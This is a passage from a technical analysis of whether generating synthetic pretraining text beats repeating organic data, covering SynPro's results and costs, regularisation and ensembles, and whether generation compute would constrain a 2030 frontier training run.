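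If $w$ falls to zero or below, the rule sets no upper limit on ρ, which means only that any useful synthetic text is better than another repetition. A sensible developer would have stopped repeating the text by then, so the real alternatives are to stop training or to use the compute in some other way. The last column of the table should be read with caution because few large models would still gain anything from a fortieth repetition.

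Roberts and colleagues come closest to testing the rule, because they count the compute used for generation. In their experiment with 5 billion organic tokens, ρ was two thirds, so rewriting should be worthwhile once $w$ is below 0.6 times $v$. For the 3-billion-parameter model, their results imply that the best run made about 2.4 passes over the organic text at the smallest budget, and only about 4.7 with eight times as much compute. Nearly all the additional compute went into generating rewrites and training on them, which rose from 20% to 80% of the total. Roberts and colleagues tested only six mixtures, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that with a ρ of two thirds, rewriting becomes the better choice after a handful of passes.

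Developers can also make repetition more useful with little extra compute. Chai and Xiong split repeated text into tokens differently on each pass, so that the model trained on the same words as new sequences. This slightly hurt the model at four epochs or fewer, but at 16 epochs it lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte, which removed about three quarters of the damage from going from 4 epochs to 16. The method needs no generator, only somewhat longer sequences. The spacing of the repeats also matters, since training on each part of the corpus many times in a row was far worse than going through the whole corpus before repeating any of it.

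### SynPro

The most complete public accounts of a data-bound training run come from SynPro, which Yu and Xiong of Carnegie Mellon University introduced in May 2026. They trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, giving each a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of organic text.

SynPro starts with a generator of about 1 billion parameters, which turns each organic document into new training text in two ways. It rephrases the document, changing the wording and removing debris from web scraping, and it converts the document into another format, such as questions and answers or a comparison. The model being trained then learns from the organic and synthetic text together until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving. At that point, reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to suit that model's current state. The adjusted generator rewrites the whole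 organic corpus again, the new text is added to the training mixture, and training continues. The process stopped helping after three rounds.

During reinforcement learning, the generator produces eight versions of each document, and three rewards determine which kinds of output become more likely:

- The quality reward is a score from a small language model that rates text on 13 criteria, such as coherence.
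- The faithfulness reward depends on the task. A rephrased document has to be close to its source in meaning and structure and not much longer. For reformatted text, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge decides whether the source supports it.
- The influence reward favors text that the trained model still has something to learn from. Yu and Xiong briefly train a copy of the model on the reference set and measure how much its loss on the synthetic text falls. Text whose loss falls a lot probably teaches similar things to the reference set, so training on it should help in return.

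Calculating influence this way takes two forward passes per text. Training on each candidate separately to see what it does would take far more.

Without the faithfulness reward, more of the gain could come from distilling the generator. In a sample of 1,000 documents, the judge rated 96.1% of SynPro's reformatted texts faithful, compared with 34.8% for the generator before reinforcement learning and 55.0% for one trained without the faithfulness reward. The same judge had supplied the reward, so the 96.1% is probably too high. A separate check of names found a smaller gap, with names matching the source at least 80% of the time in 76% of SynPro's texts and 62% of the original generator's.

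Yu and Xiong also fine-tuned their own 400-million-parameter model to follow instructions and used it as the generator. It gave 4.8 times the effective tokens of repetition, compared with 5.2 times for the outside generator. Most of the gain evidently didn't depend on a better-trained generator, though the judges were still outside models.

Effective tokens here means the amount of distinct organic text that would give the same average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests after one pass. The fresh-text column shows a model trained only on distinct organic tokens, with the same number of tokens as the SynPro model.

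| Trained model | Organic tokens | Accuracy with repetition | With SynPro | With fresh text | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion |

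SynPro gave 5.2, 3.7 and 3.4 times as many effective tokens as repetition. Two methods that repeated only selected parts of the text barely improved on ordinary repetition. An earlier method by the same researchers, which only rephrased the text, gave 1.7 times as many effective tokens as repetition at 400 million parameters and 1.4 times as many at 1.1 billion.

These multiples may overstate SynPro's benefit. The reference set is a collection of instruction tasks, so the influence reward could steer the generator toward text that resembles the tests. However, the 1.1-billion-parameter model also improved on ordinary text. Its loss fell from 2.855 to 2.771 on held-out text from the organic corpus's source, and also fell on two other collections. The model therefore learned more than a format, but these losses don't show how many tokens the improvement is worth.

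### What SynPro cost

Yu and Xiong report GPU-hours for the two smaller models. The GPU-hours for repetition are calculated from the number of training tokens and the training speed they measured.

| | 400 million, repetition | 400 million, SynPro | 1.1 billion, repetition | 1.1 billion, SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens trained on, including repeats | 10.9 billion | 48.0 billion | 39.3 billion | 56.8 billion |
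| H100-hours for pretraining | 37 | 162 | 343 | 496 |
| H100-hours for training the generator | 0 | 26 | 0 | 29 |
| H100-hours for generating text | 0 | 33 | 0 | 89 |
| Total H100-hours | 37 | 221 | 343 | 614 |
| Effective tokens per H100-hour | 179 million | 154 million | 45 million | 93 million |

At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro took 1.8 times as many GPU-hours as repetition for 3.7 times the effective tokens. At 400 million, it took six times as many GPU-hours for 5.2 times the effective tokens, so each effective token required slightly more GPU time than with repetition.

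The generator explains only part of the difference. It had about 1 billion parameters in both cases, so generating the text took a larger share of the smaller model's hours. But even excluding generation time, the 400-million-parameter run would have taken 4.4 times as long as repetition, because it trained on 48 billion tokens instead of 10.9 billion. The 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.4 times as many tokens as its counterpart trained on repeated data.

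Repetition was also more effective per token for the smaller model. It stopped helping after about 14 passes, by which point each training token had been worth 0.61 fresh tokens on average. For the larger model, it stopped helping after about 18 passes, at an average of 0.39. With SynPro, the average was 0.71 for the smaller model and 1.01 for the larger one. The smaller model therefore had a higher ρ, more effective repetition and less valuable synthetic text, all of which make synthesis less worthwhile under the break-even rule.

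SynPro still made sense at 400 million parameters because repetition had stopped working. Another 184 hours of repetition would have added nothing, while using those hours for SynPro added 27.5 billion effective tokens. If fresh text had been available, the developer should have used it, because one pass over 34.1 billion fresh tokens would have taken 115 hours at the same training speed, instead of 221 with SynPro. For the larger model, 57.4 billion fresh tokens would have taken about 501 hours instead of 614, so SynPro came fairly close to matching fresh text in compute time.

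SynPro's multiple over repetition fell with each step up in model size, but the largest model had only 2 billion parameters. A developer can't extend this trend to frontier models without knowing how $v$ changes.

### Getting more from the same text

Besides generating text, developers can improve on ordinary repetition by changing how they train on the data they have. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can get on a fixed corpus if compute doesn't matter. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, much less than even the smallest model could use, and began by tuning weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling a model's parameters toward zero during training. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, whereas with the usual setting a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter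 one.

Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, which are groups of models that train separately on the same text and average their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and learns somewhat different patterns, so the group predicts better than its members. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the best they expected from a single model of any size.

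The gain was measured as data efficiency, meaning how many times more text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. The ordinary recipe already repeated its data, with the number of epochs and parameters tuned.

| Method | Data efficiency | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One regularised model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | Trained |
| One regularised model, unlimited size | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
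| Five regularised models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 | Trained |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

Stronger weight decay takes no extra FLOP per token, so a data-bound developer should try it before generating anything. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual setting cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Less overfitting keeps $w$ higher for longer, which lowers the break-even ρ for synthesis. Yu and Xiong didn't compare SynPro with a heavily regularised model, so part of its advantage over repetition might disappear against a better-tuned baseline. SynPro and stronger weight decay might also work well together.

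Training an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each takes 23 times as much compute as training one model with 300 million for the same number of epochs, and each prediction also takes 23 times as much. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed for predictions by distilling an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

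This distillation uses synthetic data. The ensemble generated text without a prompt, and the new model trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Generating each token with all eight models takes 16 FLOP per parameter, and training one model on that token takes 6, so ρ is about 2.7 for a single pass, excluding the compute for training the eight. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated text for a successor of the same size, ρ was one third on the same basis. The successor still did about as well as the regularised recipe was expected to do at unlimited model size.

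The benefits also appeared in a more practical test, in which Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Eight models that trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained with the standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but smaller training batches accounted for nearly four of the ten percentage points gained over the standard settings on 4 billion tokens. Weight decay didn't help in this test.

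The scaling laws predict that the gains in pretraining will persist with more text. This prediction was tested on up to 1.6 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of a current large training corpus.

### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rule applies to the next token, but most published values of $v$ are averages over a whole corpus. Using an average can make further generation look worthwhile when it no longer is. It is sensible to add rewrites until the next one is worth no more per FLOP than the next repetition.

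Suppose, for example, that each token in the first rewrite of a document is worth one fresh token, that later rewrites lose value with a decay constant of 4 versions, and that the value of repetition follows the 2023 law. Suppose also that rewriting and repetition don't affect each other's value. With a ρ of 0.15, a developer who plans 15 repetitions should also make about three versions of each document, and one who plans 40 should make about ten. With a ρ of 3.6, the first developer should make none and the second about four. A higher ρ therefore reduces the amount of synthetic text worth making, even when ρ is far below the level at which none is worth making.

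ρ also excludes development runs. Hugging Face used 111,000 H100-hours on experiments for FinePhrase. Spread over a training run as large as Arcee's Trinity Large, with about 40% synthetic text, those experiments would add roughly 0.2 to the ratio in GPU-hours. For a small model, they would outweigh everything else. Yu and Xiong tuned the weights of their three rewards in advance and exclude this tuning from the 614 hours because they treat it as one-time work.

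Testing whether synthetic data is worth generating also takes compute. The experiments in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used more than 250,000 H100-hours, and the result for larger models is still in dispute. A developer might reasonably skip the test and generate a modest amount of text with a small model, since at a ρ of 0.15 a wrong guess about $v$ wastes little generation compute.

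Reusing a synthetic corpus across models lowers ρ. After 15 repetitions and with $v$ at 0.7, the 70-billion-parameter rephraser has a ρ of 3.6 against a threshold of 0.85, so generating the text for one model takes far more compute than it saves. If five models of the same size share the text, ρ falls to 0.72, which is below the threshold.

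## Whether generation compute would limit a 2030 training run

Generating a synthetic token can take almost no compute compared with training on it, because a frontier model can be much larger than the model that rephrases text for it. But a frontier run around 2030 could need hundreds of trillions of these tokens. Whether generation compute would limit the run depends mostly on how large the generator must be and how much of its output the developer discards.

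### The largest run that looks feasible

In 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It based this forecast on estimates of the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. One constraint is latency, the minimum time a training step takes no matter how many chips share the work.

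| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, for a network of US data centers | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would draw about 6 gigawatts, and the hardware would cost around $200 billion. Generating text uses the same power and chips, so if these are the scarce resources, generation leaves less compute for the training run.

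The data range corresponds to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens. Epoch AI's central estimates are about 500 trillion tokens for text and 400 trillion for images and video. Together these would be just enough for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but only if a video token is as useful for training as a text token. Epoch AI thought synthetic data would probably help and that developers might be able to generate as much as they needed with enough compute, but it left synthetic data out of the forecast because the evidence was mixed.

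Today's training runs are far smaller than 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, an article from The New York Times, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will grow by the remaining factor of 200 in a little over three years, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP around 2030 would fit the trend.

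Anthropic uses less compute per model. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes the training stages after pretraining. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov's rough figures are 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next, larger model.

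At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^27 needs 58 trillion. A developer with access to the whole stock of human text would have enough for either run.

Frontier training runs may never get much larger. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, because algorithms are improving so fast. Kaplan adds that compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

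Generation would take more compute relative to training if the training run were smaller. A compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters. If a generator with 1 trillion parameters rephrased text for that model, ρ would be 0.73, compared with 0.016 for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. However, the smaller run would need less synthetic text.

### Filling a gap of 516 trillion tokens

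With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula $C = 6ND$ becomes $C = 120N^2$. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP then has about 41 trillion parameters and needs about 816 trillion tokens. If the effective stock of human text is 300 trillion tokens, which already allows for repetition, the run is short by about 516 trillion tokens.

Suppose the developer fills the whole gap with synthetic text and each synthetic token is worth one fresh organic token. For rephrasing, the generator reads one token for every token it writes, and the developer keeps all of the output, so the generator processes two tokens for each one kept. For reasoning, the generator also writes nine tokens that the developer discards for each output token, and only 20% of the output passes the checks, so it processes 55 tokens for each one kept. Neither case includes the compute for checking.

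The table's last column assumes that 2 × 10^29 FLOP must cover both generation and training, so the training run shrinks until both fit.

| Generator | Method | Compute added to the full-size run | Training run that fits in the budget, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Rephrasing | 0.003% | 2.0 × 10^29 |
| 1 trillion | Rephrasing | 1% | 1.98 × 10^29 |
| As large as the trained model | Rephrasing | 42% | 1.45 × 10^29 |
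| 1 trillion | Reasoning | 28% | 1.54 × 10^29 |
| As large as the trained model | Reasoning | 1,160% | 0.42 × 10^29 |

Generation compute would not limit the training run if the developer used the 3-billion-parameter rephraser. Even with Qwen3-8B, at a rental cost of about $129,000 per trillion tokens, generating all 516 trillion tokens would cost $67 million, about 0.03% of the cost of the training hardware.

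Generating the data with a reasoning model as large as the trained model would take nearly 12 times as much compute as the training run. If generation took as long as training and used chips equally well, it would draw about 70 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates 2 to 45 gigawatts for the largest distributed training network in the US in 2030, so generation compute would limit the run in this case.

The 1-trillion-parameter reasoner is harder to judge. Generating data with it adds 28% to the run's FLOP, but about 85% to its chip time if generation achieves 10% utilisation and training 30%. Its long reasoning could lower utilisation further. Starting generation years before the run, on older chips, would reduce competition with training for chips.

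### Training a larger model instead

A developer short of text could also use the compute to train a larger model instead of generating synthetic data. With 300 trillion effective tokens, 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with 111 trillion parameters, 2.7 times the compute-optimal size.

The loss formula gives a rough idea of how much worse that model would be. Epoch AI uses an exponent of about 0.35 for model size. If the exponent for data is the same, the model-size term and the data term are equal in a compute-optimal run. Having 2.7 times less text raises the data term by 42%, and having 2.7 times more parameters lowers the model-size term by 30%. The reducible part of the loss, everything above the floor $E$, therefore grows by a factor of

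$$\frac{2.7^{0.35} + 2.7^{-0.35}}{2} \approx 1.06$$

A compute-optimal run of 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP would reach the same loss. The shortage of text is therefore equivalent to having about 30% less compute, a small effect for a run missing almost two thirds of its text.

Filling the whole gap with synthetic text makes sense only if it leaves more than about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP for training. In the last column of the table, the 1-trillion-parameter rephraser easily exceeds this threshold, and the 1-trillion-parameter reasoner exceeds it by a modest margin. A rephraser as large as the trained model barely exceeds it. A reasoning generator of that size falls far short, so it would make sense only if its tokens were far more useful than ordinary ones.

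The calculation probably favors the larger model too much. Nobody has tested the formula near this scale, and larger models overfit repeated text sooner. The larger model would also need 2.7 times as much compute per user request, so a developer with many users might use more compute on generation in order to train the smaller model.

A developer would probably fill most of the gap with rephrased text and reserve reasoning, which takes more compute, for the subjects where it helps most. If a reasoning generator as large as the trained model produced 1% of the 816 trillion tokens, or about 8 trillion, it would add 18% to the compute. That is still a large increase for so little text, and at 5% of the text the increase would be more than 90%.

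### Other stocks and other model shapes

The size of the gap is very uncertain. The 90% interval for the stock runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and sparse or deliberately overtrained models need more than 20 tokens per active parameter. Nesov, who earlier assumed 120, now guesses that about 60 is optimal for a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. The next table varies the stock and the number of tokens per active parameter, and keeps the run at 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

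| Tokens per active parameter | Stock, trillion tokens | Missing, trillion tokens | Added by 1-trillion rephraser | Added by 1-trillion reasoner | Added by reasoner as large as the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 716 | 1.4% | 39% | 16 times the run |
| 20 | 300 | 516 | 1.0% | 28% | 12 times |
| 20 | 1,000 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 100 | 1,314 | 2.6% | 72% | 17 times |
| 60 | 300 | 1,114 | 2.2% | 61% | 14 times |
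| 60 | 1,000 | 414 | 0.8% | 23% | 5 times |
| 120 | 100 | 1,900 | 3.8% | 105% | 17 times |
| 120 | 300 | 1,700 | 3.4% | 94% | 16 times |
| 120 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 55% | 9 times |

Rephrasing would add less than 4% to the run's training compute even if the rephraser had 1 trillion parameters, and the experiments on rephrasing gave little reason to use more than 8 billion. With 3 billion parameters, the worst case in the table would add about 0.01%. The compute needed for rephrasing with a small model would therefore not limit a run this large under any plausible data stock or model shape.

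The compute used by the 1-trillion-parameter reasoner depends much more on these inputs. The reasoner adds no compute if the stock is large and the model is dense, but it needs slightly more compute than the training run if the stock is small and the model is sparse.

### Whether the rewrites would keep their value

It is unclear whether each of those 516 trillion tokens, rephrased with little compute, would be as useful for training as a fresh token. The largest synthetic corpus with a published breakdown, DatologyAI's, has a little over 8 trillion tokens, about a sixty-fifth as many.

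Developers can use only about 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens of web text, so if each rewrite were as long as its source, they would need roughly 3 to 10 versions of every usable page. At 120 tokens per parameter, they would need 9 to 34 versions. In small experiments, later versions of a page improved models much less than the first, but it is unclear whether the same would hold for a frontier model.

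If rewritten tokens are worth less than fresh ones, the extra compute goes mostly into training. If each is worth half a fresh token, the developer has to train on 1,033 trillion synthetic tokens to match 516 trillion fresh ones, which raises the training compute by 63%. Generating the additional text with a small rephraser would still take almost no compute. If each is worth a tenth of a fresh token, the run needs 6.7 times as much training compute.

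Rephrasing that uses little compute could also turn a data limit into a compute limit, because the developer would need more compute to train on a larger volume of weak text. This assumes that volume can make up for low value. If the value of further rewrites falls towards zero, as it does in some of the fitted curves, no amount of compute would overcome the shortage of data.

### How good the generator has to be

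Epoch AI's estimate that generation takes about as much compute as training is based on a different kind of text. The calculation starts with a frontier model that has $N$ parameters and a developer who wants to use its output to train a model with ten times as much compute. In a compute-optimal run, the new model has $\sqrt{10}$ times as many parameters. To write text as good as a model of the new size could, the generator reasons step by step, which Epoch AI took to need ten times the usual inference. The ratio is therefore

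$$\rho = \frac{10 \times 2N}{6 \times \sqrt{10}\,N} = \frac{\sqrt{10}}{3} \approx 1.05$$

This leaves out rejected text and the reading of source documents. With a 20% yield, ρ would rise to about 5.

The factor of ten may also be too low. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark scores for models trained with different amounts of compute, and estimates that saving a factor of ten in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). Epoch AI's ratio would then be 2.6. In one of the examples, on a test of graduate-level science questions, the token counts differ by only a factor of 14, which would give a ratio of 1.5.

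Extra inference also eventually stops helping. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and Epoch AI puts the usual plateau at 10 to 100 times the normal amount. A developer therefore can't count on a weak generator to produce arbitrarily good text by reasoning for longer.

Epoch AI's main assumption is that the generator's output has to match the standard of the model being trained. Rephrasing existing text doesn't require this, and neither does generating proofs that a program can check. The estimate therefore applies best to long, original text on subjects where no program can check the result, which is also where there is the least evidence that synthetic pretraining data works.

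Epoch AI gives a precedent for a much higher ratio. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, as to train the network on them. But the rules of Go determine the winner of each game without any error or extra work. A developer generating essays on economic history has no such rules to judge them by, so using that much compute would probably improve the model less.

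### Falling inference prices

Inference prices are falling so quickly that a calculation based on today's generators could look outdated by 2030. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running a whole set of benchmarks, which also reflects how many tokens each model uses. That cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a factor of 27 in a weighted average that leaves out one outlying performance level.

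These declines are for fixed performance and come from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as fewer FLOP. A task that stays equally hard, such as rewriting a web page as a tutorial, will keep getting cheaper. If a generator with 1 trillion parameters can write useful reasoning today and a model a tenth its size can in 2030, the 28% in the main case falls to 2.8%.

The saving is much less certain if the developer always needs the best generator available. In that case, the training data for each new frontier model must include solutions to harder problems, and the best generator may still be nearly as large as the model it helps to train. Whether generating verified reasoning data limits a 2030 run probably depends more on whether the developer needs the best generator than on the size of the text shortage.

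Ruiloba Portilla discusses a loop, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a model uses extra inference to write better text than it normally would, a new model of similar size trains on that text, and the new model becomes the generator. If it works, a developer could keep improving models without larger training runs, and most of the compute would go into inference. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that falling costs and smaller models have put the conditions for such a loop in place, but that it's impossible to tell from the data whether any developer is running it.

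### Text that users have already paid for

Developers also generate a lot of text by serving customers. In *We aren't running out of training data*, an essay written for his newsletter Interconnects when GPT-4o was new, Nathan Lambert assumed that ChatGPT handled 10 million queries a day with answers of 1,000 tokens each, which would give OpenAI 10 billion candidate tokens a day. He expected this to exceed a trillion a day as inference clusters grew, and guessed that OpenAI's direct cost of generating a trillion tokens was at least $5 million.

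Usage has since grown far beyond that estimate. *AI Loops 101. What a Gigawatt of Data Center Buys* (Parekh, 2026) puts it at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or 516 trillion about every five days. This total may include prompts as well as answers, and agents working on long tasks process the same files repeatedly, so the amount of new text is probably much smaller. Parekh later argues in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (2026) that the usual debate about scaling leaves out synthetic text and the traffic between AI agents.

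Another estimate of the volume comes from Epoch AI's forecast that developers will use about 20% of their compute in 2030 to serve the previous year's models and 80% to train new ones. If a training run uses 2 × 10^29 FLOP, this split gives 5 × 10^28 FLOP for serving. That is enough to process about 1,200 trillion tokens if the served model has 20 trillion active parameters, or 25,000 trillion tokens if it has 1 trillion.

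For text like this, ρ includes only the compute for selecting and checking it, because the answers had to be generated anyway. Selection can take a lot of compute if most of the text is useless. Suppose the developer needs 516 trillion tokens and keeps one candidate token in 100. Having an 8-billion-parameter model read every candidate once would add 0.4% to the run's compute. Using a 1-trillion-parameter model instead would add 52%.

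Much of the text would also be nearly identical, since millions of people ask for similar emails and code. Many conversations are private. The most useful parts may be new information from users, such as a correction or a report that a program crashed.

### Where people are still needed

Interconnects argues for synthetic data but expects human data to remain the last input that developers can't replace. Models can't write good examples of tasks they fail badly at, so developers will keep paying people to write them. On this view, more inference can extend the existing stock of text but can't supply knowledge or skills that are in neither the text nor the model.

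Epoch AI is more optimistic and thinks automatic checking might extend beyond code and mathematics, for example to judging whether a research paper is original or a story is coherent, because language models have done about as well as people at some evaluations of this kind. It also warns that if the checks are imperfect, data quality may stop improving however much compute the developer uses.

The two views mostly concern different kinds of text. Models can generate algebra exercises if a program can check the answers, but people still need to record new laws, unpublished experiments and dialects with few speakers online. Such text may make up a small share of a frontier model's training tokens, so human data could be irreplaceable without limiting the size of the run.

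Reinforcement learning also needs inference, because the model has to attempt many tasks. According to 凤凰网, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan attributes gains like these to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses the same chips that could generate synthetic pretraining data, so a developer who gets more from it may leave part of the text gap unfilled.

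### Who would gain

If inference capacity limits who can make good training text, companies with many chips have an advantage. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies with many users also get candidate training text as a by-product of serving them. Interconnects predicted that the shortage would hurt developers of open models most, because the large companies would rarely release what they generated, and then only after a year or more.

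The advantage is much smaller for rephrasing. Interconnects mentions rumors that a license for Reddit's data cost about $60 million a year, too much for companies such as Cohere and Mistral. The same money would now pay for about 465 trillion tokens of rewrites, at the rental cost of running Qwen3-8B. A mid-sized company could afford that but would still need good pages to rewrite, so the advantage lies with whoever has the broadest crawl, the best filters or exclusive licenses.

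Large-scale reasoning is different because generating 516 trillion tokens with the 1-trillion-parameter reasoning model would take 5.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 57 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's entire training run. Only a few companies could do that by 2030. Smaller developers could pool their resources to build a shared corpus, but a company that had paid for one by itself would have little reason to give it away.
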